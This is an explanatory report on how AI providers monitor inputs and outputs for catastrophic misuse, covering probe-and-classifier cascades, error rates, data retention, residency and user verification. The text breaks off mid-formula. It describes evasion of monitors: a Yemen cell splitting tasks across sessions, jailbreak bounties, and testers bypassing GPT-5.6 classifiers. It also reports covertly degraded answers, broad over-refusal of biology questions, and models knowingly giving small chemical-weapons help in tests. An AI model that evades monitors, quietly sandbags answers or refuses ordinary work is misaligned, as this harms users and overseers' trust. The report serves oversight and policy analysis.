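# Monitoring AI Inputs and Outputs for Catastrophic Misuse: Privacy-Preserving Methods and Cross-Border Limits

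## What is monitored, by whom and why

In misuse monitoring, an AI provider (the company that runs a model and serves it to users) checks exchanges for signs that someone is trying to do harm. An exchange is one user input and the model's output. Providers look for many kinds of abuse, including fraud, spam and child sexual abuse material. The most serious is catastrophic misuse, which means using AI to try to cause mass harm, mainly through biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons or a large-scale cyberattack.

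Monitoring AI inputs and outputs raises two main questions. The first is whether automated monitoring can catch enough misuse without people reading everything. The second is whose law governs the material when the user, the server and the provider's headquarters may be in three different countries. On the first, de Mello Barreto (2025) pointed out in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that conversations with an AI can expose intimate thoughts and personal relationships, unlike the records US law requires banks to keep. There is less guidance on the second. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of twenty ways to govern AI models while they are running, Ansari (2026) judged the legal groundwork for such monitoring underdeveloped compared with the technology.

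### The path of a request

A biologist at a company in Munich asks a chatbot how to keep a line of human kidney cells alive. Her laptop encrypts the question, so nobody on the network between her and the provider can read it. The provider's servers decrypt it, because most commercial systems process inputs as readable text. The provider first identifies the account, meters the traffic for billing and routes the request to a data centre in a particular region. These steps don't require reading the question, but they already yield signals, such as a spike in an account's activity.

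The content itself is open to examination at four points:

- The input. Software can check the question before the model starts on it, and can stop it there.
- The internal activations. As the model works through a text it computes long lists of numbers that encode the text so far. A probe, a very small classifier, reads those numbers instead of the words.
- The output. The provider can check the answer while the model is still producing it and cut it off halfway.
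- The stored log. Once the answer has gone back to Munich, the provider may keep a copy of the exchange and examine it later, next to others from the same account or from different ones.

Many businesses reach a model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which may run its own checks in addition to the provider's. According to Ansari, Google's cloud platform has an abuse-monitoring tier for certain powerful models, including several from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

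The monitor is the automated system that examines exchanges at one or more of these points. It consists of one or more classifiers, which are models that assign an exchange to a category or give it a score for belonging to one. If a classifier for biological weapons scores the Munich question at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the provider's threshold is 0.9, nothing happens. A score of 0.95 would raise a flag, which would be a false positive because the biologist means no harm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It can be low even when the false positive rate is tiny, because harmless exchanges vastly outnumber harmful ones.

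Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude prompted or specially trained for the task. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), several can run at once, each checking for one type of harm, and together they must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

### Blocking, detection and investigation

Blocking happens while the user waits. If a classifier is triggered, the provider can stop the answer or steer it. For example, Anthropic's system can add to the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, so that the model handles the request more carefully.

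Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a separate monitor is still needed, mostly because the refusals can fail. Users find "jailbreaks", wordings that get round the training, and sometimes no trick is necessary. Axios, in *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), reported that Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had found "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in some settings where the model operates a computer, and that in some tests the models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons.

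Detection afterwards searches the stored log for behaviour that seems wrong only when many interactions are viewed together. Anthropic's methods include hierarchical summarisation, in which software condenses each interaction into a short summary, then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse across the account. Investigation, which people carry out, is slower still. Anthropic's threat-intelligence staff compare odd account behaviour with outside reports, monitor hacker forums, and study the worst cases for patterns the classifiers missed. This can lead them to ban a whole group of accounts.

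A case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its threat report of September, illustrates how the layers divide the work. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Real-time safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The members hid what the software was for and split the job across sessions, so that no single session gave the purpose away. Investigators eventually found the cell and banned its accounts. By then it had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude. In another case a buyer in Moscow used Claude to obtain restricted goods for Russian defence customers, and Anthropic remarked that each of his requests looked mundane by itself: a price quote, a tender document, a supplier search. No classifier that judges one exchange at a time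 could be expected to catch him. (Both cases concern conventional arms and trade controls, which already lie outside the catastrophic categories as most people would draw them.)

### Accounts, contracts and places

How much of this monitoring applies to a user depends on the account. Someone who signs up for a consumer chatbot accepts the provider's terms, and US providers generally treat the privacy policy as consent to monitoring, though de Mello Barreto notes that lawyers often question whether that is enough. He also found that US law gives providers considerable room to monitor and lets them pass information to the police in an emergency, but does not clearly require them to do so.

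A negotiated contract governs a business account. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs by default, but Ansari lists two ways business customers can change that. "Modified abuse monitoring" leaves the customer's content out of the logs. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a promise not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request. ZDR still permits checks on the input, activations and output, but it removes the stored log that most later detection depends on.

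Data retention has become the main point of friction between providers and their largest customers. Anthropic argued in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the most sophisticated misuse runs across many sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough. It therefore began to keep data for a limited period, starting with its model Claude Fable 5. Many regulated customers found this hard to accept, since banks, hospitals and law firms, among others, have strict rules about who may see their files. Anthropic's answer is customer-held storage, in which the records stay in the customer's own cloud account, Anthropic's software analyses them, and flags go to the customer's staff.

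Data residency and data sovereignty are easy to confuse. Data residency is where a provider physically stores and processes data. If the Munich company keeps its exchanges on servers in Frankfurt, the data resides in Germany. Data sovereignty is a state's claim that data about its people or institutions falls under its own law and out of reach of other states. A German ministry would be asserting sovereignty if it refused to let an American-owned provider handle patient files even in Frankfurt, because a US court might order the parent company to produce them. The provider could not resolve that objection by moving its servers.

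Residency settings are also less precise than their name suggests. When Ansari collected the documentation in May 2026, Anthropic's setting offered a choice between the United States and "global". Providers' settings generally record where a request enters and where it goes next, but not which machine did the computing.

### How strong is the evidence of a threat?

The justification for monitoring ordinary users this extensively depends on whether AI makes mass harm more likely. The evidence for biology is mixed. Anthropic switched on stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 (2025) because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training work towards a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (Último Segundo, 2026) describes the exercise behind that decision. Participants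 had up to two days to draft a hypothetical plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with an unprotected Claude. Those with Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes. But the exercise tested only planning, which is far short of producing a weapon, and Anthropic itself describes the risk as low-probability and high-impact.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help improves novices' work in a laboratory. They gave 153 people with minimal experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. All had the internet, and about half also had the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers off. The tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is a common laboratory tool. Four of the 77 participants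 with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This is the sceptics' best evidence, and it deserves weight because it is the largest trial of its kind and the people who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI. It is still weaker than the headline suggests, because so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hardly anyone had expected so few to finish. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), biosecurity experts and virologists for predictions beforehand, and the forecasts that Hong and colleagues cite were 27% with AI and 12% without. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated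 that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and attribute part of the novices' failure to bad advice from the models. The usual explanation had been that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that no text can supply. In the gene-assembly task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right DNA fragments. According to the notebooks, however, 27 of the 60 went on to use a wrong combination and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 did (41%). That figure probably overstates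 how well novices in general would do with the right fragments, since those who chose them may have been abler anyway. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so it is hard to treat the trial as reassurance about current models, and only a repeat with newer ones would settle the question.

The effect is much larger on computer-based tasks, which require no manual skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, and did better than experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so novices with AI were still wrong most of the time.

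Novices may be the wrong people to study. The biology users whom Anthropic reported blocking in 2026 were scientists, and some of the requests seem to have come from state laboratories, according to Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's analysis. Anthropic could not tell whether the work was legitimate. Volz explained in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that research leading to a vaccine can look much like research that makes a pathogen more dangerous, and that the company chose to err on the side of caution. The cases are therefore evidence that people make worrying requests, but not that anyone was building a weapon. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford quoted by Enikos, calls the net effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity "relatively limited". Anthropic's position has shifted over the year. In its September report,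 it placed its 2025 models well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and contrasted them with its current ones.

Little dispute remains that AI helps real cyberattackers. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign it had detected in mid-September, in which attackers manipulated its coding tool into attempting to infiltrate about 30 organisations around the world. Fortune (2025) reported that the company attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and that the AI had carried out attacks itself rather than only advising. Ten months later Anthropic wrote that this use of AI had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. One espionage operation, which it linked to Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever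 a security product detected it. A criminal group used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

Anthropic is the main source for these cases. It picked the most striking ones, and it has products and policies to defend. The cases involve espionage, theft and extortion, which are serious but fall short of mass harm. In the case closest to physical damage, extortionists broke into an energy company and then claimed they could remotely control the current in car chargers in customers' homes.

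## Limiting a monitor to catastrophic categories

Keeping a monitor to catastrophic misuse means limiting its scope: the list of harms it may look for and the uses the provider may make of its flags. A provider or a legislator can set that limit in three places:

- The written rules. Before developers train a classifier, they write down which content is harmful and which is harmless.
- The labels. A classifier can return only the answers its developers gave it. If its sole output is a score for biological weapons, it has no way to report tax fraud.
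- The rules on use. A law, contract or company policy can restrict what the provider does with a flag, such as blocking the answer, banning the account, showing the exchange to a reviewer or passing it to the police.

Limiting only a monitor's labels, its written rules or the use of its results does little good if the others are left open. If a provider has a single label, "biological weapons", but its written rules cover most of virology, the monitor will flag vaccine researchers under that label. If the label and the written rules are both narrow but nothing restricts use, a reviewer who opens a flagged exchange might learn that the user is in the country illegally, and the provider's own policy would not stop it from passing that on. Restricting only the use is probably the weakest option. The monitor would still sort everybody's conversations into categories of every kind, and the provider's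 promise to ignore most of the results would last only until it changed its policy or a court ordered it to hand them over.

Some monitors have no fixed labels. Anthropic's account summaries, for example, are free text, so they can mention anything a user has discussed. The only limits on them are the instructions to the model that writes them and the rules on their use. For monitoring that governments require, de Mello Barreto suggested a strict rule on use, a statute that would bar the police from using the data for anything except preventing catastrophic harm, even if they found evidence of another crime.

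### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the best-documented method for turning rules into a classifier. The method starts with a "constitution", a list of principles that defines classes of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas. With Claude's help, the researchers then generate many invented requests and answers for every class. They vary these by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Finally, they train an input classifier and an output classifier on this data, along with a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor to reduce false alarms.

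The permitted classes define the classifier's scope as much as the forbidden ones do. A classifier trained on forbidden examples without similar permitted ones would tend to flag anything on the same subject. Training on invented examples also helps protect privacy, because developers don't need to read their customers' conversations to do it.

A monitor's scope is easy to widen. Anthropic noted that the technique works for any topic and that its staff can quickly revise the constitution to cover new attacks. This is useful for security, but it also lets a provider add a subject by writing new principles and retraining. Users would not notice the change until one of their own requests fell into the new category.

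A trained classifier doesn't follow its constitution exactly, either. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of content that is very likely harmless but that the classifier blocks as a precaution. This margin can be very large. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Over the following weeks, its staff consulted internal and external experts, rewrote the constitution with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still flagged harmful requests and research with both peaceful and military uses. In the company's tests, the update cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 refused by about 85%, so Anthropic had come to regard most of what it had been blocking as safe to answer.

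### Where the line falls in each field

How closely rules can track catastrophic harm depends largely on how many people have an innocent reason to ask. Nuclear weapons are probably the easiest case. Universities teach reactor physics and hospitals use radioactive isotopes, but hardly anyone outside a government weapons laboratory needs to design a warhead. Chemical weapons are almost as easy because the list of main agents is fairly short and well known, although research on pesticides and poisons comes close to weapons work.

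Cyber is the hardest category. Escape, an offensive security testing company, pointed out that asking a model to find a broken authorisation check and prove it exploitable amounts to describing an attack, and that a defender asks for the same thing to close the gap. The two requests can be identical word for word. They differ in whether the person has permission to test the system, which the text of the exchange can't establish. According to Escape, Anthropic deals with this by dividing cyber requests into two classes. It blocks uses that are almost always malicious, such as developing ransomware, for everyone. It also blocks high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but verified defenders can apply to have that block adjusted.

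Where to draw the dual-use line is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic has already moved it. Fable 5's original cyber classifiers covered offensive tasks broadly. With the next version, introduced in September in *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic began to let users look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent) and for scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to a different model. Anthropic expected the change to reduce interventions per session by about 60% for users of its coding tool.

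Biology falls between cyber and the other weapons fields in how much legitimate work overlaps with weapons work. Much of biology, like interpreting a blood test, has nothing to do with weapons. The overlap is in research, where legitimate work can require the dangerous material itself. Anthropic's examples are live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

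Chemists have not benefited much from the clearer line in their field. Anthropic treated chemistry and biology as one area in Fable 5 and at launch diverted most requests in both. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced cheaper access for academics, but researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to its less capable Opus models.

### Claude Fable 5 and the classifier users could not see

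When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. A year later, when announcing Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain a narrow selection of bioweapons queries was enough. It had grown concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky biological research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

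The announcement listed new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When a classifier was triggered, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead and the user saw a notice. More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, but fallbacks could be much more common in particular kinds of work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused or rerouted their test prompts. The fallback rate on one programming benchmark was 100%.

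Anthropic had built another classifier, covering frontier AI development such as building the infrastructure to train large models, but left it out of the announcement. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company disclosed it in a paragraph of the system card, a 319-page safety document, which said that users would not see it working. Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, preserves the original description of the methods, which were altering the user's prompt, using "steering vectors" that push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or slightly adjusting the model's parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

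The reaction began within hours and included people who usually side with the company on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to tools for his work in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that labs use safety as a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same, which would both advance the frontier and concentrate power.

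Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and promised to make the safeguard visible by sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other fields. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be aimed more narrowly and raises very few false alarms. The trade-off is real, and the company warned that users might meet more false positives as it refined the classifiers. But the trade-off was a poor reason for secrecy here, because secrecy left customers with no way to tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary failure.

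Anthropic kept the category itself. Willison welcomed the new visibility but thought it would have been much better to drop these refusals altogether. In the revised version of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic defended them by arguing that helping other developers build powerful AI faster could be dangerous if those developers lack comparable safeguards. It admitted that it was uncertain how severe that risk is, and added that using Claude to build competing models already broke its terms of service.

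That argument may have merit, but it has little to do with catching someone who is trying to make a weapon. Two of the four areas that Fable 5's new classifiers covered, distillation and frontier AI development, were aimed at people building AI models, some of them Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic used the same kind of classifiers it had built for weapons, and it needed nobody's permission to do so. Critics found out because the company disclosed this in its system card on launch day. A provider that left out that disclosure might have gone undetected for much longer. To be sure that no provider is doing so now, outsiders would need a technical way to check what the classifiers detect.

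The limits on use would not have helped. For Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, Anthropic promised not to use the exchanges it retains to train new models or for "any non-safety-related purpose". But it classed slowing down rival developers as a safety measure, so the promise presumably allows it to use the exchanges for that. A rule that names the harms the data may be used to address would be tighter than one that relies on the word "safety". Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the page that lists the models under its special retention rules, is worded even more loosely. Automated systems review the retained data to flag "harmful content", and the company decides which models to add to the list. It had designated six by November 2026.

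### Access for people who prove who they are

If a provider can't tell a defender from an attacker by the text of a request, it can vet users, relaxing restrictions for those it approves and keeping them broad for the general public. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, proposed this for specialised biology models in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (January 2026). Developers would grade each tool by risk and check users' legitimacy accordingly. Users would access the tool through the developer's servers, which makes oversight possible.

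The most detailed scheme in operation is for security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it opens up | Who may apply | Default limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations only | 75 |
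| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only | 25 |

Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Part of Anthropic's reasoning in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* is that early access gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers obtain models of similar ability. OpenAI restricted its own cyber model within two weeks of Anthropic doing so, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026).

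OpenAI's biology access program admits selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards can cause researchers a lot of friction, and lists biosafety and security controls among the things the company examines before granting access. Anthropic developed its equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government. In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. By November, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply for the successor model.

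These schemes reduce false positives for the people who suffer most from them, but applicants must give up some privacy. Anthropic requires individuals to have a passport or other government photo ID ready, and may ask for a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and describe what their security teams do. Small testing firms without formal accreditation must supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. Members must also let Anthropic retain their data, unless their organisation already has an exemption for its most capable models. Anthropic therefore holds the names of people who look for weaknesses in other people's systems and a record of what they found, which would be valuable to a thief. An earlier version of the rules, in Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, let customers with zero data retention limit this exposure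 by setting up a separate workspace for this work.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. A European grid operator that wanted to test its own control systems with Claude at this level would therefore have to accept that the US government might learn of its plans. Many European governments would object to that, whatever the contract said.

Vetting also favours established researchers. AppSec Santa described a researcher whom Claude's safeguards blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, and guessed that the approval depended on public work tied to a particular organisation, such as conference talks and published vulnerabilities. A student, or someone with good reason to publish under a pseudonym, would have much less to show. Anthropic also has its own interest in biology, the field in which it judges who is legitimate.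 It announced in June that it would do early-stage drug research, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, and its protein designers already use the unrestricted model. The conflict is mild for now, since the company intends to work on diseases that drug firms find unprofitable, but Howard made the same complaint about AI research.

### Narrow lists and new threats

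De Mello Barreto argued for a narrow scope for any monitoring that US law might one day require. Automated systems would scan only for pre-defined indicators of catastrophic risk, such as attempts to get help with building biological weapons or hacking critical infrastructure. Providers could not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk, and independent boards would check whether the scope of monitoring was expanding. His reasons are partly constitutional. When the Supreme Court upheld record-keeping duties for banks in 1974, it gave weight to the fact that they covered specific categories of transactions and were not general surveillance. He thinks courts might be even less accepting of blanket monitoring of AI conversations, because they reveal much more. This legal argument doesn't apply to a company that monitors on its own initiative, because the Fourth Amendment restrains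 only the government. A narrow scope also has a practical advantage for both required and voluntary monitoring, because an outsider can check a short, closed list much more easily than a general power to look for harm.

The main objection is that a list of indicators covers only what its writers thought of. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The model outperformed specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained it for the task. A list drawn up a year earlier could easily have left this task out. Anthropic also warned that sophisticated groups exploit ambiguity by disguising dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological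 and chemical weapons programmes.

This objection works well against a list that nobody can change, but less well against a narrow one. Revising a constitution and retraining a classifier takes weeks, as the biology update showed, so a provider can keep the list short and add to it when tests reveal a new danger. The provider owes users notice of each addition. An attacker learns very little from a published heading like "frontier AI development", and far more from watching which individual requests fail. Anthropic's worry about probing is therefore a reason to keep the detailed rules confidential, but hardly a reason to hide that a category exists.

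The case for broad categories is also much stronger for some consequences than for others. If a classifier wrongly sends a question about toxicology to an older model, the user gets a somewhat worse answer and nobody has to read the exchange. The same mistake could lead a reviewer to read a scientist's unpublished work, or the provider to report her to the police. A provider could reasonably use broad rules for rerouting while a new model's abilities are still uncertain, and a much shorter list of categories for any action that reveals a user's conversations or identity to other people. It would need separate labels for the two purposes and a rule against treating a rerouted request as grounds for suspicion.

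## How the classifiers work and how often they are wrong

Whether a person should ever read a flagged exchange depends largely on how often flags are wrong. The share of flags that are wrong depends on the classifiers' error rates and on how rare real misuse is. Providers have published some error rates, but the frequency of real misuse is still largely a guess.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, is one of the fullest accounts of a working monitor. The monitor's 2025 predecessor was trained from a written constitution and used one classifier for the input and another for the output. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests,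 or about one in 260.

### A probe, then a larger classifier

The newer system is a cascade of two checks. The first uses very little compute and screens all traffic, while the second uses much more and screens only what the first flags as suspicious.

The cheap check is a probe, which runs while the main model is answering. At every token, it multiplies each activation by a weight it learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

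P(harm) = σ(w·a + b)

Here *a* stands for the activations from all layers joined into one list, *w* for the weights, *b* for a constant and σ for a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The total before σ is applied is called a logit. A logit of 0 means even odds of harm, and a higher logit means harm is more likely.

A probe adds almost no computation, because the main model has to produce the activations anyway. In Anthropic's worked example, which uses Google's Gemma 3, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a paper on probes that screen requests to AI agents, puts the gap between a probe and a separate language model at about a million-fold.

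Training a probe is harder than running one because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to score each token, and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that beginning as harmless. Anthropic therefore gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. It also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that a single alarming word would not trigger the probe. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract weapons information, the best version let through roughly 1.4%. That was almost as good as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small but complete language model. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than that classifier did.

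When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a larger classifier, which Anthropic also built from Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the input and output together, since an answer can look harmless until one sees the question. The system then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the biologist in Munich asks how to keep a virus out of her kidney cells. The probe gives her exchange a logit of 2, which means an 88% probability of harm. The larger classifier gives it −6, or about 0.2%. The combined logit is −1.6, which is about 17%. If the threshold for blocking were 50%, she would get her answer and never learn that a second classifier had examined it. (These scores are invented, but the weights are Anthropic's.)

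Averaging the probe with the larger classifier helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic compared how they ranked the recorded attacks and found that their rankings agreed less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

### Published costs and refusal rates

Anthropic ran the finished system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Based on the combined score, the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or about 1 in 110 escalated exchanges.

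The paper compares four designs. The cost column shows each design's cost relative to Anthropic's rebuilt version of the 2025 design, which is set at 100. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
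| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and larger classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that its cascade cut computation 40-fold compared with its second design, which ran a Haiku-sized model over every exchange and used 50% more computation than the first design. Compared with the first design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Some of the reduction also came from newer models and better engineering, which Anthropic could have applied without a cascade. The company estimates that the cascade adds about 1% to the computation for traffic to Claude Opus 4, so computing expense is no longer much of a reason to leave any exchange unchecked.

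Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but Anthropic's rebuilt version of the 2025 design already refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The designs guarded different models at different times, so small differences in their refusal rates may mean little.

The 0.05% figure is also an average over everything people ask Claude, for a monitor that looked for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. Anthropic's later monitors cover more categories. Claude Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model in up to 5% of sessions. This higher rate is probably due largely to the broader categories, but it is also counted per session, and a session contains many exchanges.

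### The 1,700 hours of attacks

Anthropic tested the final system by offering outsiders up to $35,000 to break it. Participants had to find one method that would extract detailed answers to all eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. Language models graded each answer against a list of key points taken from an unprotected model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score.

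Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness after 30 hours of work, but no method that succeeded on all eight questions.

This was a substantial test, and Anthropic made it easier for the attackers in some ways by supplying practice questions and marking schemes. But the comparison rests on too few serious weaknesses to show that the final design is the most robust of the four. At the rate recorded for the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would be expected to turn up three or four, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the rate for the cascade without a probe, the expected number was 1.7, close to the one actually found. The safer conclusion is that the final design is about as robust as the earlier ones and costs a small fraction as much to run.

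### Monitors at Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind built its probes for cyberattacks, where harmful and harmless requests are hardest to tell apart. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the tests that informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. They compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model told to act as a classifier:

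| Harmless material wrongly flagged | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |

A security professional was therefore around ten times as likely as an ordinary programmer to set off the probe by mistake. This was partly deliberate, because Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a legitimate security question. A provider that serves mostly programmers has good reason to choose those weights, but defenders get more false alarms as a result.

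Google's cascade also differs from Anthropic's in which exchanges the probe classifies on its own. The probe passes exchanges with very low scores and flags those with very high ones, and only the uncertain ones in between go to Gemini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

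Error rates measured on one kind of text may not carry over to another. One of the Google designs wrongly flagged about 1% of short harmless prompts but 82% of very long ones. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that certain words made their probes wrongly flag low-stakes text. *Prompted to Discriminate* reports that adding an instruction to classify the request made probes better at spotting malicious inputs from sources absent from their training data. Naming the actual criterion in that instruction helped further at very low false positive rates, the only rates a provider could tolerate.

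OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a cascade that checks the topic first. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, a "safety reasoner", a language model trained for the purpose, places the answer in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. A working biologist's exchanges would therefore routinely reach the safety reasoner, whereas Anthropic's probe is meant to escalate only exchanges that look harmful. For the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations, as probes do. When one of them flags an answer, the system pauses the answer and checks it, then blocks it or lets it continue.

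OpenAI tested the whole system on deliberately difficult examples and reported that it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The results table gives no false positive rate, so readers can't work out from it how many flags would be correct. OpenAI's cyber safeguards for the most capable GPT-5.6 model block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, but the company warned that they can create friction for harmless users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model itself also refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

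Testers have got past deployed classifiers, including those for GPT-5.6. The UK's AI Security Institute got past that model's classifiers in the cyber domain in every round of testing OpenAI had reported by the launch.

### Why most flags are wrong

A false positive rate of 0.05% sounds like a guarantee that flags are nearly always right. But precision also depends on how rare harmful exchanges are:

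precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

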